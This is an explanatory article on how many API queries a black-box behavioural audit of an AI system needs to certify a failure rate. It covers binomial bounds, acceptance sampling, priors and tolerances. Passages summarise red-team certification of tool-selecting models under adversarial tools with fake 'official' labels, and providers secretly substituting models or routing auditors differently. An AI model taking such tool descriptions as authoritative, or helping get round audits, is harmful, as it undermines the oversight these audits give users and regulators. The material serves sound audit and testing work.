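# How many queries a black-box audit of an AI system's API needs before it can certify a result

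## What a behavioural audit of an API measures and what its certificate claims

In a behavioural audit of an AI system, an auditor examines what the system does rather than how its developer built it. The auditor sends the system prompts, reads the answers and grades each one against a written standard. Outsiders usually reach a commercial language model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which a program sends a prompt to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. They can't see the model's training data or its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. A query is one call to the API that returns one answer. Each query costs money and takes time, so every auditor has a query budget, the largest number of queries they can or will send. At the end, the auditor issues or refuses a certificate, a written claim about the system's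 behaviour.

The number of queries a certificate needs depends on its wording. Suppose a customer asks an auditor to certify, at 95% confidence, that an assistant behind an API gives prohibited answers, such as working instructions for credit-card fraud, to fewer than 1% of prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The prompts might be a random sample of last month's user questions, and a person or another language model might grade the answers.

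### What the auditor can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to choose inputs and observe outputs. The paper argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because models with the same training data or the same architecture can behave quite differently. Outside researchers often have only black-box access, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes, while a company's own teams may see everything.

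*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) stresses what an auditor limited to queries misses. Access to the weights lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what it is capable of, and the developer's documents help an auditor design better-aimed tests. This access matters less for measuring the assistant's failure rate over a given distribution of prompts, which depends only on inputs and outputs and can be estimated from queries. Searching for the worst thing the assistant could say is a separate task, usually called red teaming. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because red teaming can show that a failure exists without estimating how common it is.

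*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That seems too strong for an API, because the provider can replace the model overnight or route the auditor's account to a different model from everyone else's.

### Three kinds of claim

The requirement on the assistant concerns its failure rate. A failure is a single answer that breaks the rule. Each failure counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. The true failure rate, p, is the probability that the assistant gives a prohibited answer to one prompt drawn from the distribution and sent once. The pass mark, p₀, is 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up the certification of language models in this form, with the failure rate as the average of those zeros and ones.

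Other audits measure a quantity without setting a pass mark. Hartmann and colleagues audited models that score text, for instance for toxicity. They wanted to estimate, to within ±0.02, how much better a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones for one demographic group than for another. That margin is the tolerance, d. In this kind of audit, "failure" means that the reported gap is more than d from the true gap, which can happen even when the model is perfectly fair. Whether a tolerance is tight enough depends on the size of the gap being measured. In one of their two cases, a commercial model (GPT-4.1-mini) matched biographies to occupations, and the gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045. With an estimate accurate to ±0.02, an auditor could barely distinguish the smallest of those gaps from zero.

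The remaining kind of claim concerns identity, that is, whether the API serves the model it advertises. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, treat an honest provider's answers as draws from the advertised model's distribution P. A provider that sends a fraction f of requests to a cheaper model, with distribution R, produces the mixture

(1 − f)P + fR.

They call the case f = 1 substitution and anything between 0 and 1 dilution. A failure is now a request that another model answered. Grading will not reveal it, since the cheaper model's answer may be good, so the auditor has to compare the answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the advertised one. The kinds of claim can overlap. For example, *SLICE* (2026) seeks an interval for f instead of a yes or no, which turns a question of identity into a measurement.

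### Two errors, a tolerance and a number of queries

An auditor who passes or fails systems can make two kinds of error. A false pass is certifying a system that does not meet the claim. The auditor caps the probability of a false pass at α, and the confidence level is 1 − α, so 95% confidence means α = 5%. A false fail is refusing to certify a system that meets the claim, and its probability is β.

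These two probabilities, the tolerance and the number of queries n hang together: once the auditor has fixed three of them, the fourth follows. With a pass mark, the part of the tolerance falls to the distance between the pass mark and the failure rate of a system that the auditor would be sorry to turn away. (A plain measurement has no pass or fail, so β drops out, α becomes the probability of missing by more than d, and any two of α, d and n determine the third.)

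Factory inspectors have long used the same arithmetic. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for a statistics package, works through a plan for accepting or rejecting batches of goods. The inspectors want to accept a batch with 1.5% defective items 95% of the time, and a batch with 10% defective items only 10% of the time. To do this, they need to check 52 items and accept the batch if at most 2 are defective. If they can check only 30 items and still want to accept the bad batch no more than 10% of the time, they have to reject any batch in which they find a defect. They would then reject the good batch about 36% of the time, up from about 4%.

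An audit needs the most queries when the true success rate is close to the threshold for passing. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports audits of claims that a chosen set of a neural network's internal parts succeeds at a task more often than some threshold. The procedure certified 220 of these claims, after 32 to 45,329 queries each. Three more claims, all with a threshold of 98%, were still uncertified after 200,000 queries each. Their observed success rates were 98.04% to 98.10%, so the claims may well have been true, but the query budget was too small to establish them.

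The customer's requirement sets α at 5% and the pass mark at 1%. It does not specify β or how far below 1% an assistant must be before it should have a good chance of passing, so it does not determine n.

### Who has to prove what

The textbook terms for the two errors are confusing here. A hypothesis test starts with a null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the data would be very unusual if it were true. The significance level is the maximum probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true.

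Feng and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above the pass mark, so a 5% significance level limits false passes, which protects users. Zhang and colleagues' null hypothesis is f = 0, meaning the provider is honest, so the significance level limits false accusations. *KBF* (2026), another identity test, works the same way. Its auditor asks for numerical facts, counts the answers that differ from the reference model's, and reports DIFFERENT if the count is too high to be noise at the 5% level, and SAME otherwise. SAME is weak evidence of honesty when the auditor has sent few queries, because a small sample often fails to detect a provider that swaps models on some requests.

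"5% significance" can therefore mean a limit on false passes, which protects the public, or a limit on false fails, which protects the provider. Quality control uses the second meaning. NIST, the American standards institute, defines the Type I error of a sampling plan as rejecting a batch of acceptable quality and calls its probability the producer's risk. The terms "false pass" and "false fail" avoid the confusion. If α stands for the probability of a false pass throughout, then Zhang and colleagues' α, for flagging an honest provider, becomes β, and their δ, for missing a substitution, becomes α.

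The choice of null hypothesis also determines who carries the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* illustrates this with New York City's Local Law 144, which lets employers use automated hiring tools only after a bias audit. The city's rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis. An employer gains by handing over as little data as possible if the auditor presumes the tool compliant, but has a strong incentive to supply evidence if the auditor presumes it non-compliant. Because a significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, no amount of honest data can produce the significant result the rules require when a compliant tool is presumed compliant.

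Regulators in other fields have deliberately reversed the presumption. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* has analysts of field studies start by assuming that a pesticide does harm, partly because readers so often take a failure to find harm as proof that there is none. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* describes the same reversal in drug testing, where a manufacturer has to show that a new drug works as well as the standard one. A safety certificate for the assistant should reverse the presumption too.

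### Three numbers that people call a confidence threshold

The 95% confidence level in the assistant's audit describes the audit procedure, while the 1% pass mark is the standard the assistant has to meet. A model's own confidence score is an output of the system under audit, like the toxicity scores that Hartmann and colleagues collected. If the provider runs a filter that blocks any answer scoring above 0.8 for risk, that threshold is a setting of the assistant. Moving it changes p, but the auditor learns nothing from it about how far to trust the audit.

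The notation and terminology in the literature are confusing. Feng and colleagues write α for the pass mark, which they call a tolerance, and ζ for the permitted probability of a false pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses "tolerance" to mean the significance level.

### What the certificate is conditional on

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a statistical test checks its hypothesis together with every assumption about how the data came about, and that any of these assumptions can make the result misleading if it is wrong. An audit's certificate should state what it assumes about the prompt distribution, the system version, the settings and the grader.

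The distribution can change the verdict. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested language models that pick a software tool to carry out a user's request. They added tools whose labels, such as "official" or "v2", suggested an authority they did not have, ran 1,000 trials of ten rounds each, and counted a trial as a failure if the model chose badly even once. They certified, at 95% confidence, that the model succeeded in at most about 20% of such trials, far below its performance on the clean set of tools. Each figure is correct for its own conditions. The assistant's 1% likewise applies only to the stated prompts, and an auditor who drew from a collection of known jailbreaks would be measuring a different p.

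*GenOS* (2026) requires the auditor to hold fixed the model version, the context, the tools and the decoding policy (the rule for picking the next word, including how much randomness it allows). If the provider changes the version midway or reuses stored answers, the auditor has to analyse the runs separately or use a method that allows for the dependence between them. An identity certificate does not cover all of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately do not count a changed randomness setting as a violation, because it earns the provider no extra money when customers pay by the length of the text. The right model at the wrong setting could therefore pass their audit and still give more prohibited answers than the certified assistant did.

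The grader's errors affect the result because the auditor observes the share of answers that the grader marks as prohibited. Without correction, an assistant that never breaks the rule would fail the audit if the grader wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers.

### What 95% confidence means for one certificate

The certificate's 95% confidence level describes the audit procedure. If the procedure were applied repeatedly to systems that fail on 1% of prompts or more, it would pass them at most one time in twenty. Most readers will take the certificate to mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 1%, but the confidence level does not give that probability. The assistant's p is a fixed number, either below 1% or not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* applies the same strict interpretation to intervals. An interval is the output of a procedure that captures the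 true value in a fixed proportion of samples, and it has no further meaning within the theory.

Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people with scientific training interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made almost no difference. Researchers have since criticised the questionnaire on methodological grounds, but later surveys found similar difficulties.

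The share of certificates that are false depends on how many of the systems submitted for audit meet the claim. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* works through an example of 1,000 experiments, and the same arithmetic applies to audits. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are good, meaning they meet the claim, and a good system passes 80% of the time. At α = 5%, the auditor certifies 80 good systems and up to 45 of the 900 bad ones, so as many as 36% of the certificates are false. If 900 of the 1,000 are good, the auditor certifies 720 good systems and at most 5 bad ones, so fewer than 1% are false. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) makes the argument by analogy with medical screening, where most positive results for a rare disease can be wrong even with a decent test.

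Those counts of bad systems are upper limits, because the probability of a false pass comes near 5% only for a system at the pass mark. The simplest rule allows no prohibited answers at all. Under that rule, a sample large enough to give an assistant that produces prohibited answers 1% of the time a 5% chance of passing would pass one that produces them 3% of the time about once in 9,000 audits. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, for example, reports 220 certificates, each with a 5% error level. That would have allowed for about eleven mistakes, but all 220 claims held up on a separate validation sample.

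An auditor who wants to state the probability that this particular assistant meets the claim must also assume how likely the various failure rates were before the first query. Greenland and colleagues point out that this probability can be calculated, but that it then depends on that assumption, called the prior distribution, as well as on everything the ordinary certificate already assumes.

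## How many answers it takes to certify a low failure rate

The simplest rule is to send the assistant n prompts, drawn independently from the stated distribution, and certify it only if every answer is acceptable. Suppose the assistant is exactly at the pass mark and gives a prohibited answer to 1% of prompts. The probability of a false pass is then the probability that it answers all n prompts acceptably, which is 0.99ⁿ. This is 37% after 100 queries and 13% after 200, and it first drops below 5% at 299. A worse assistant is less likely to pass, so 299 queries keep the probability of a false pass under 5% for every assistant that should fail.

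For any pass mark p₀, the auditor needs (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀).

With α = 0.05 and p₀ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the smallest n is 299. The table shows the smallest n for other pass marks and confidence levels when no answer fails.

| Pass mark | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
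|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few queries because α enters the formula through its logarithm. At a 1% pass mark, making false passes ten times rarer takes 229 more queries, whether the auditor is going from 90% confidence to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%. Lowering the pass mark by a factor of ten, however, requires about ten times as many queries. A request for "99.9% confidence" therefore takes far fewer queries to meet than a request for a failure rate below 0.1%, although the two sound alike.

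For 95% confidence, n is about 3/p₀ when p₀ is small, because ln(1 − p₀) is then almost exactly −p₀ and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. This "rule of three" gives 300, 3,000 and 30,000 queries for the last three rows of the table, slightly more than necessary. Conversely, after n answers without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no bad events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

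*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public collections of harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such prompts would have no failures on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time, on the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and on the 2,100 prompts of the largest collection in that review about 12% of the time. A clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, and a clean result on 2,100 gives 0.14%. These collections are therefore large enough for a 1% pass mark but too small for 0.1%. Even at 1%, a clean result on AdvBench would not satisfy the assistant's customer, whose requirement concerns different prompts.

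### Allowing a few failures

An auditor can permit some failures and still certify the assistant, but this requires more queries. The standard tool is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

Suppose 628 queries produce two prohibited answers, an observed rate of 0.32%. The auditor wants to know how high the true rate could be without making such a good result very unlikely. For any candidate rate p, the probability of at most two failures is the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two:

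(1 − p)⁶²⁸ + 628p(1 − p)⁶²⁷ + 196,878p²(1 − p)⁶²⁶.

The multiplier 628 is the number of places where a single failure could fall, and 196,878 is the number of possible pairs of places. If p were 0.5%, the sum would be 39%, so two or fewer failures would not be surprising. The sum falls to 12% at p = 0.8% and to 5% at just under 1%, which is the 95% upper limit. This limit is below the pass mark, so the assistant passes.

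With k failures in n queries, the upper limit U is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j queries out of n. If k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = α, which is the zero-failure rule again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives its own requirement this way, and offers its figure of about 2,995 error-free cases for a 0.1% limit as an illustration rather than a universal sample size.

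A spreadsheet can compute U directly as the value below which a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k places a share 1 − α of its probability. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use this form to certify guardrails, which are language models instructed to block malicious requests. They set an upper limit on the share of attacks that a guardrail lets through, so n counts only the malicious prompts. If an auditor sends a guardrail 10,000 prompts and only 100 are attacks, n is 100, and the upper limit is about 3% even if the guardrail blocks all 100.

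The bound is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself, whatever the sample size. The probability of a false pass never exceeds α, though it may be slightly lower. For two failures in 628 queries, it is 4.98%.

### Why the normal approximation fails

Introductory courses teach a different formula. It takes the observed failure rate p̂ and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

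p̂ + 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ is zero and so is the standard error. The upper limit is then 0%, even after a single query.

The formula is still inaccurate when the audit finds one failure. It would put the upper limit below 1% after one failure in 265 queries, whereas the exact bound requires 473 queries. An assistant whose true failure rate is 1% has at most one failure in 265 queries about a quarter of the time, so the false-pass rate would be about five times the intended 5%.

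The normal approximation suits rare failures poorly because the normal curve is symmetric, while a count of rare failures is skewed and cannot go below zero. The formula also estimates the spread from the same few failures, so a sample that happens to contain unusually few gives both a failure rate that is too low and a margin of error that is too small. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject the approximation for safety certificates on these grounds, citing earlier work which found that it behaves erratically near 0 and 1 and that its intervals contain the true rate far less often than their stated confidence level.

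### How often a good system passes

The customer wants few false passes, but the provider also cares about false fails. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed. It has a 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, chance of getting through 299 queries without a failure, so the auditor would refuse it a certificate about 26% of the time.

Sending more queries under the same zero-failure rule makes this worse, because each query is another chance to fail. The auditor has to permit more failures as the number of queries grows. The next table shows each plan's chance of passing at different true failure rates. Every plan has a false-pass probability of at most 5% at the 1% pass mark.

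| Failures allowed | Queries | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 86% | 74% | 55% | 41% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 473 | 98% | 92% | 76% | 59% | 32% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 628 | 99.6% | 97% | 87% | 71% | 39% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 1,049 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 57% | 5% | under 0.01% |

Allowing two failures in 628 queries cuts the provider's risk at a true failure rate of 0.1% from 26% to about 3%, but requires roughly twice as many queries. The customer is no less protected, since an assistant with a 1% failure rate still passes at most 5% of the time and a worse one is rejected more often than before.

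The method comes from industrial acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Minitab's plan of 52 items with at most two defects has the same structure. Inspectors call a row of this table, drawn as a graph, an operating characteristic curve. It shows the provider how low the assistant's failure rate must be to have a good chance of passing. To have a 95% chance of passing with no failures in 299 queries, the assistant needs a true failure rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the pass mark. The required rate rises to 0.13% if two failures are allowed in 628 queries, and to 0.25% if five are allowed in 1,049.

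The customer's requirement left β open, and the two sides can use the curve to set it. They choose a failure rate they consider good enough to pass and how often an assistant with that rate should pass. The auditor then finds the smallest plan that achieves this and still meets the customer's requirement. If they agree that an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the pass mark, should pass at least 80% of the time, the auditor must send 1,941 queries and allow up to 12 failures. The zero-failure rule needs only 299 queries, but it would reject that assistant 78% of the time.

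GS and colleagues tabulate the same growth for a 5% pass mark at 90% confidence. They test control programs for simulated robots as black boxes, and each query is a complete episode of the simulation. Certification takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. With a hundred failures, the observed failure rate is 4.4%, close to the pass mark. One program failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes but was not certified, because the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.10% after they raised it to cover nine noise settings at once.

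The auditor has to fix the number of queries and the number of permitted failures before starting. If an auditor plans for 299 queries, sees one failure, and continues to 473 in the hope of meeting the one-failure rule, an assistant with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass. The probability of a false pass then rises from 5% to about 7.6%. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This is harmless if the auditor uses it only to stop early when a pass is out of reach, and tests for a pass once, at the planned size. It breaks the guarantee if each new batch brings another chance to pass, unless the auditor uses a method designed for repeated testing.

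### Certificates for language models

Yeon and colleagues call their certificate for tool-choosing models LLMCert-T. In each round of a trial, another language model writes five competing tools, taking into account what the model under test chose in the previous round. A search program shortlists ten tools, and the trial succeeds only if the model under test picks a suitable one in all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 200 trials from each of five random seeds and pooled the 1,000 results to compute a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound.

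They tested four open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, against five kinds of interference. The upper limits below are for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Interference | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Useless tools with labels that suggest authority | 20% |
| Near-copies that crowd the right tool off the shortlist | 20% |
| Tools that demand administrator rights | 65% |
| Descriptions that provoke a refusal | 73% |
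| Tools for a neighbouring task | 75% |

With no interference, the lower limits on the four models' success rates were 69% to 75%.

An upper limit on a system's success rate can certify that the system is unreliable. That suits a warning about misleading tools, but the assistant's customer needs an upper limit on its failure rate. The results without interference show only that the models choose badly at most 25% to 31% of the time. The sample was large enough to support a much stronger claim, since with 1,000 trials an auditor could certify a failure rate below 1% if at most four trials failed.

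The five seeds can be pooled if the trials are independent, and the results are consistent with independence. In the test with authoritative labels, the seeds' success rates ranged from 13% to 21%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.7 points with 200 trials per seed.

Yeon and colleagues chose 1,000 trials because the interval narrowed from 9.4 percentage points at 500 trials to 6.3 at 1,000, and they judged that going to 2,000 would double the cost for a gain of about 2%. That reasoning works when the success rate is near 20% and a few percentage points don't matter. An auditor with a 1% pass mark can't choose n that way, because an interval 6 points wide is too wide to certify a rate that low.

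Each trial can also take more than one call to the model under test. A thousand trials could take 10,000 calls, although the average was 4,200 because a trial stopped at the first bad choice. A safer model would make its first bad choice later or not at all, so its audit would take closer to 10,000 calls. The sample size n would still be 1,000, because the rounds within a trial depend on one another and the auditor can't count them as separate evidence.

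A certificate can also cover several models working together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) set up groups of language models, each an agent with its own rules, and gave them retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary program code, rather than a language model, checked whether each agent had obeyed its rules. They sought to certify the probability that every agent in a group obeys its rules on the same task.

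If the auditor can run the whole group and score every agent on each task, the auditor can use a plain Clopper–Pearson calculation, counting each task as one trial. The calculation is harder when the auditor knows only how often each agent succeeds and how often some pairs or triples succeed together. Multiplying the individual success rates doesn't work, because the agents don't fail independently. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, two copies of one model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the 6,000 tasks they handled. Both failed on 36.3% of those tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

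Bhardwaj and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each measured success rate, dividing the permitted 5% error among the intervals. They then find the lowest joint success rate consistent with all the intervals. In a test of four copies of one model, all four succeeded together on 53.3% of 717 tasks. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, they could certify a joint rate of only 24.6%. Adding the rates for triples raised this to 41.2%.

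Counting the joint result directly gives a much tighter bound. All four agents succeeded on 382 of the 717 tasks, and the ordinary one-sided bound on that count is about 50%. An auditor who can query the whole system should do so, and treat each run as one pass or fail. For two agents and 6,000 tasks, the indirect method came much closer, certifying 58.2% when the observed rate was 59.7%, although having fewer agents also made the problem easier.

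Neither study comes close to certifying a failure rate of 1%. Both certify rates in the tens of percent, where several hundred trials are enough for a useful result.

### What a prior distribution would save

A Bayesian auditor starts from a prior distribution over the assistant's failure rate, p, and updates it with each answer. The assistant passes when the updated probability that p is below 1% reaches 95%.

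The usual choice of prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because updating it is simple addition. Each failure adds 1 to a and each acceptable answer adds 1 to b. The prior Beta(1, 1) makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n acceptable answers it becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that p is below 1% is

1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

This reaches 95% at n = 298, one query fewer than before. Someone who starts with no opinion of this kind saves almost nothing.

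A favourable prior saves more queries. Beta(1, 100) gives a 63% chance that the assistant meets the standard before anyone has tested it, and the auditor then needs only 199 acceptable answers. The second parameter of the prior counts the same in the formula as observed acceptable answers, so the auditor has in effect credited the assistant with 100 acceptable answers that it never gave. With Beta(1, 299), the assistant would pass before the auditor sent any queries.

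A prior can also raise the number of answers required. Beta(2, 1) gives more weight to high failure rates and has the same effect as one failure already observed, so the auditor needs 471 acceptable answers in a row.

Several priors are considered "neutral", and they require different numbers of queries. A common alternative to Beta(1, 1) is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more of its weight near 0 and near 100%. Before any testing, it gives a 6% chance that p is below 1%, compared with 1% under Beta(1, 1). Using it reduces the requirement from 298 queries to about 191. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would get through 191 queries without a failure about 15% of the time, three times the customer's false-pass limit.

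The objection is that the certificate then rests partly on the prior, and the provider has an interest in a generous one. A Bayesian can answer that ignoring good evidence is wasteful. If another auditor sent the same version of the assistant 100 prompts from the same distribution last week and found no failures, those answers are as good as new ones. But the current auditor could include them in n instead of building them into a prior, provided nobody chose them because they were clean. The disagreement is over evidence from an earlier version or from similar products. Bhardwaj and colleagues rule out carrying a certificate over to an upgraded model or a different mix of tasks, and a prior based on last year's model carries over old results in much the same way, though less visibly.

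If a certificate has to convince people who don't trust the provider, it is worth running 299 fresh queries to avoid an argument over the prior. A prior is easier to defend when each query is expensive, for instance when a specialist has to grade every answer. The certificate should then state the prior and the raw counts, so that a reader who rejects the prior can redo the calculation with another.

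## Tolerance around the pass mark, inconclusive results and several claims at once

An auditor can use 299 queries to certify an assistant that almost never gives a prohibited answer. Measuring a failure rate precisely, or judging a system whose failure rate is close to the pass mark, takes many more. The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the margin of error in the first case and of the gap between the failure rate and the pass mark in the second, so halving either one roughly quadruples the queries needed.

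### The price of precision

Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the failure rate p to within a tolerance d, at 95% confidence. The score of a single answer, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The typical error of the average is its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving d therefore takes four times as many queries, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

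For large n the average roughly follows a normal curve, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to d and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/d².

The auditor doesn't know p in advance. The cautious choice is p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest.

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, avoids the normal approximation and holds for every n. The proof is short. For any positive number λ, the probability that the average exceeds p by d or more is at most

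[e^(−λd) E(e^(λ(X − p)))]ⁿ,

where X is a single score and E is the expected value. Hoeffding showed that the expected value is at most e^(λ²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. The whole expression is then at most e^(n(λ²/8 − λd)), which is smallest at λ = 4d, where it equals e^(−2nd²). Doubling this to cover errors in the other direction, and requiring the result to be at most α, gives

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2d²).

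| Tolerance | Hoeffding | Normal, p = 50% | Normal, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 738 | 385 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 | 2,401 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Hoeffding's bound needs nearly twice as many queries as the normal formula at p = 50%, but its guarantee doesn't rely on an approximation. It also covers partial scores, such as a grader's mark of 0.7 out of 1. When the variance is low, the bound requires more queries than necessary, because it allows for the worst case whatever the true rate is. *Same behavior, different mechanism* simulated audits against a pass mark of 90% success and found that Hoeffding-type bounds needed 2.1 to 2.5 times as many queries as bounds designed for yes-or-no outcomes. The variance at 90% is 0.09, compared with 0.25 in the worst case, which on its own would predict a factor of about 2.8.

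When the failure rate is low, an audit needs fewer queries to reach a given tolerance, but it usually needs a tighter tolerance. By the normal formula, 381 queries would measure a 1% failure rate to within one percentage point. An auditor learns little from an estimate of 0 to 2% when the pass mark is 1%. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of its value, between 0.9% and 1.1%, takes about 38,000 queries.

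### How close the system is to the pass mark

A pass-or-fail audit only has to establish which side of the pass mark the system is on, so a rough estimate is enough if the system is far from the mark.

The same reasoning as before gives the number of queries. Let p₁ be the true failure rate of a good assistant. To keep false passes at 5%, the highest observed rate that earns a certificate has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the pass mark p₀. For the good assistant to pass 80% of the time, p₁ has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations below that. The distance between p₀ and p₁ must hold both, so

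n ≈ [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

With a 1% pass mark, the formula gives the following.

| True failure rate | Queries for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 1,990 |
| 0.8% | about 14,200 |
| 0.9% | about 59,100 |
| 0.95% | about 241,000 |
| 0.99% | about 6.1 million |

The exact binomial plan for an assistant with a 0.5% failure rate needed 1,941 queries, so the approximation is close even at that rate. The approximation is unreliable for much lower failure rates, where the exact plans of a few hundred queries apply.

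All five assistants in the table meet the customer's requirement, but no query budget is large enough to pass every assistant that does. An assistant can always be closer to the pass mark than the budget can resolve. The customer can help by considering whether the 1% mark could be relaxed. If 1.2% were acceptable, the assistant at 0.9% would need about 7,400 queries instead of 59,100.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* tests this relationship over a very wide range. The paper experiments on circuits, the sets of internal parts that carry out a task. An auditor with only API access can't do this, but each query ends in success or failure, so the same arithmetic applies. In simulated audits with a pass mark of 90% success, the median number of queries was 1,280 when the best circuit exceeded the mark by 4 percentage points, 5,810 at 2 points, 22,500 at 1 point, 83,700 at half a point and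 about 25 billion at a thousandth of a point.

The paper also proves a lower limit on the cost. Suppose a system succeeds at rate q and the pass mark is a success rate τ. Any procedure that keeps false passes below α, and is sure to certify this system eventually, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / [q ln(q/τ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − τ))]

queries. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the average evidence that one answer provides against the possibility that the system is only at the mark. For an assistant that never fails, q is 100%, τ is 99%, and the limit becomes ln(α)/ln(0.99), or 298.1. This is the formula behind the 299 queries of the zero-failure rule.

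The limit explains why three of the circuit claims remained undecided after 200,000 queries each. Their observed success rates were 98.04% to 98.10%, just above the 98% mark. If those were the true rates, the lower limit was about 115,000 queries for the claim furthest from the mark and 729,000 for the closest. Audits in that study typically used three times the limit, so these two claims would realistically have needed about 350,000 and over 2 million queries.

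An auditor can check in advance whether a system is too close to the pass mark. The same study ran a small pilot for each claim and recorded a predicted number of queries before the real audit began. For 85% of the certified claims, the actual number was within a factor of two of the prediction. The researchers left out one claim because it seemed likely to exceed its query budget. An auditor of the assistant could do the same with a pilot of 1,000 queries. Nine failures would be a warning that certification at 1% may take tens of thousands of queries, although a pilot that small can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.9% from one of 0.6%. The auditor should leave the pilot answers out of the certifying sample, because they were used to choose its size.

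### Comparing two groups

Some claims concern a difference between two rates. The customer may ask whether the assistant gives more prohibited answers in Spanish than in English, or whether an update has made it worse. Both rates are then estimates, and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. For an audit that looks for a difference in either direction at the 5% level and has an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of queries in each group is

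n = (1.960 + 0.842)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 12% one takes about 3,840 queries per group, or 7,680 altogether. Detecting that one system's true rate of 12% differs from a fixed 10% takes only about 1,860, because the fixed figure has no sampling error. An auditor who wants to show that a new version is worse than the old one therefore needs far fewer queries if the old version's failure rate is already known from a very large sample.

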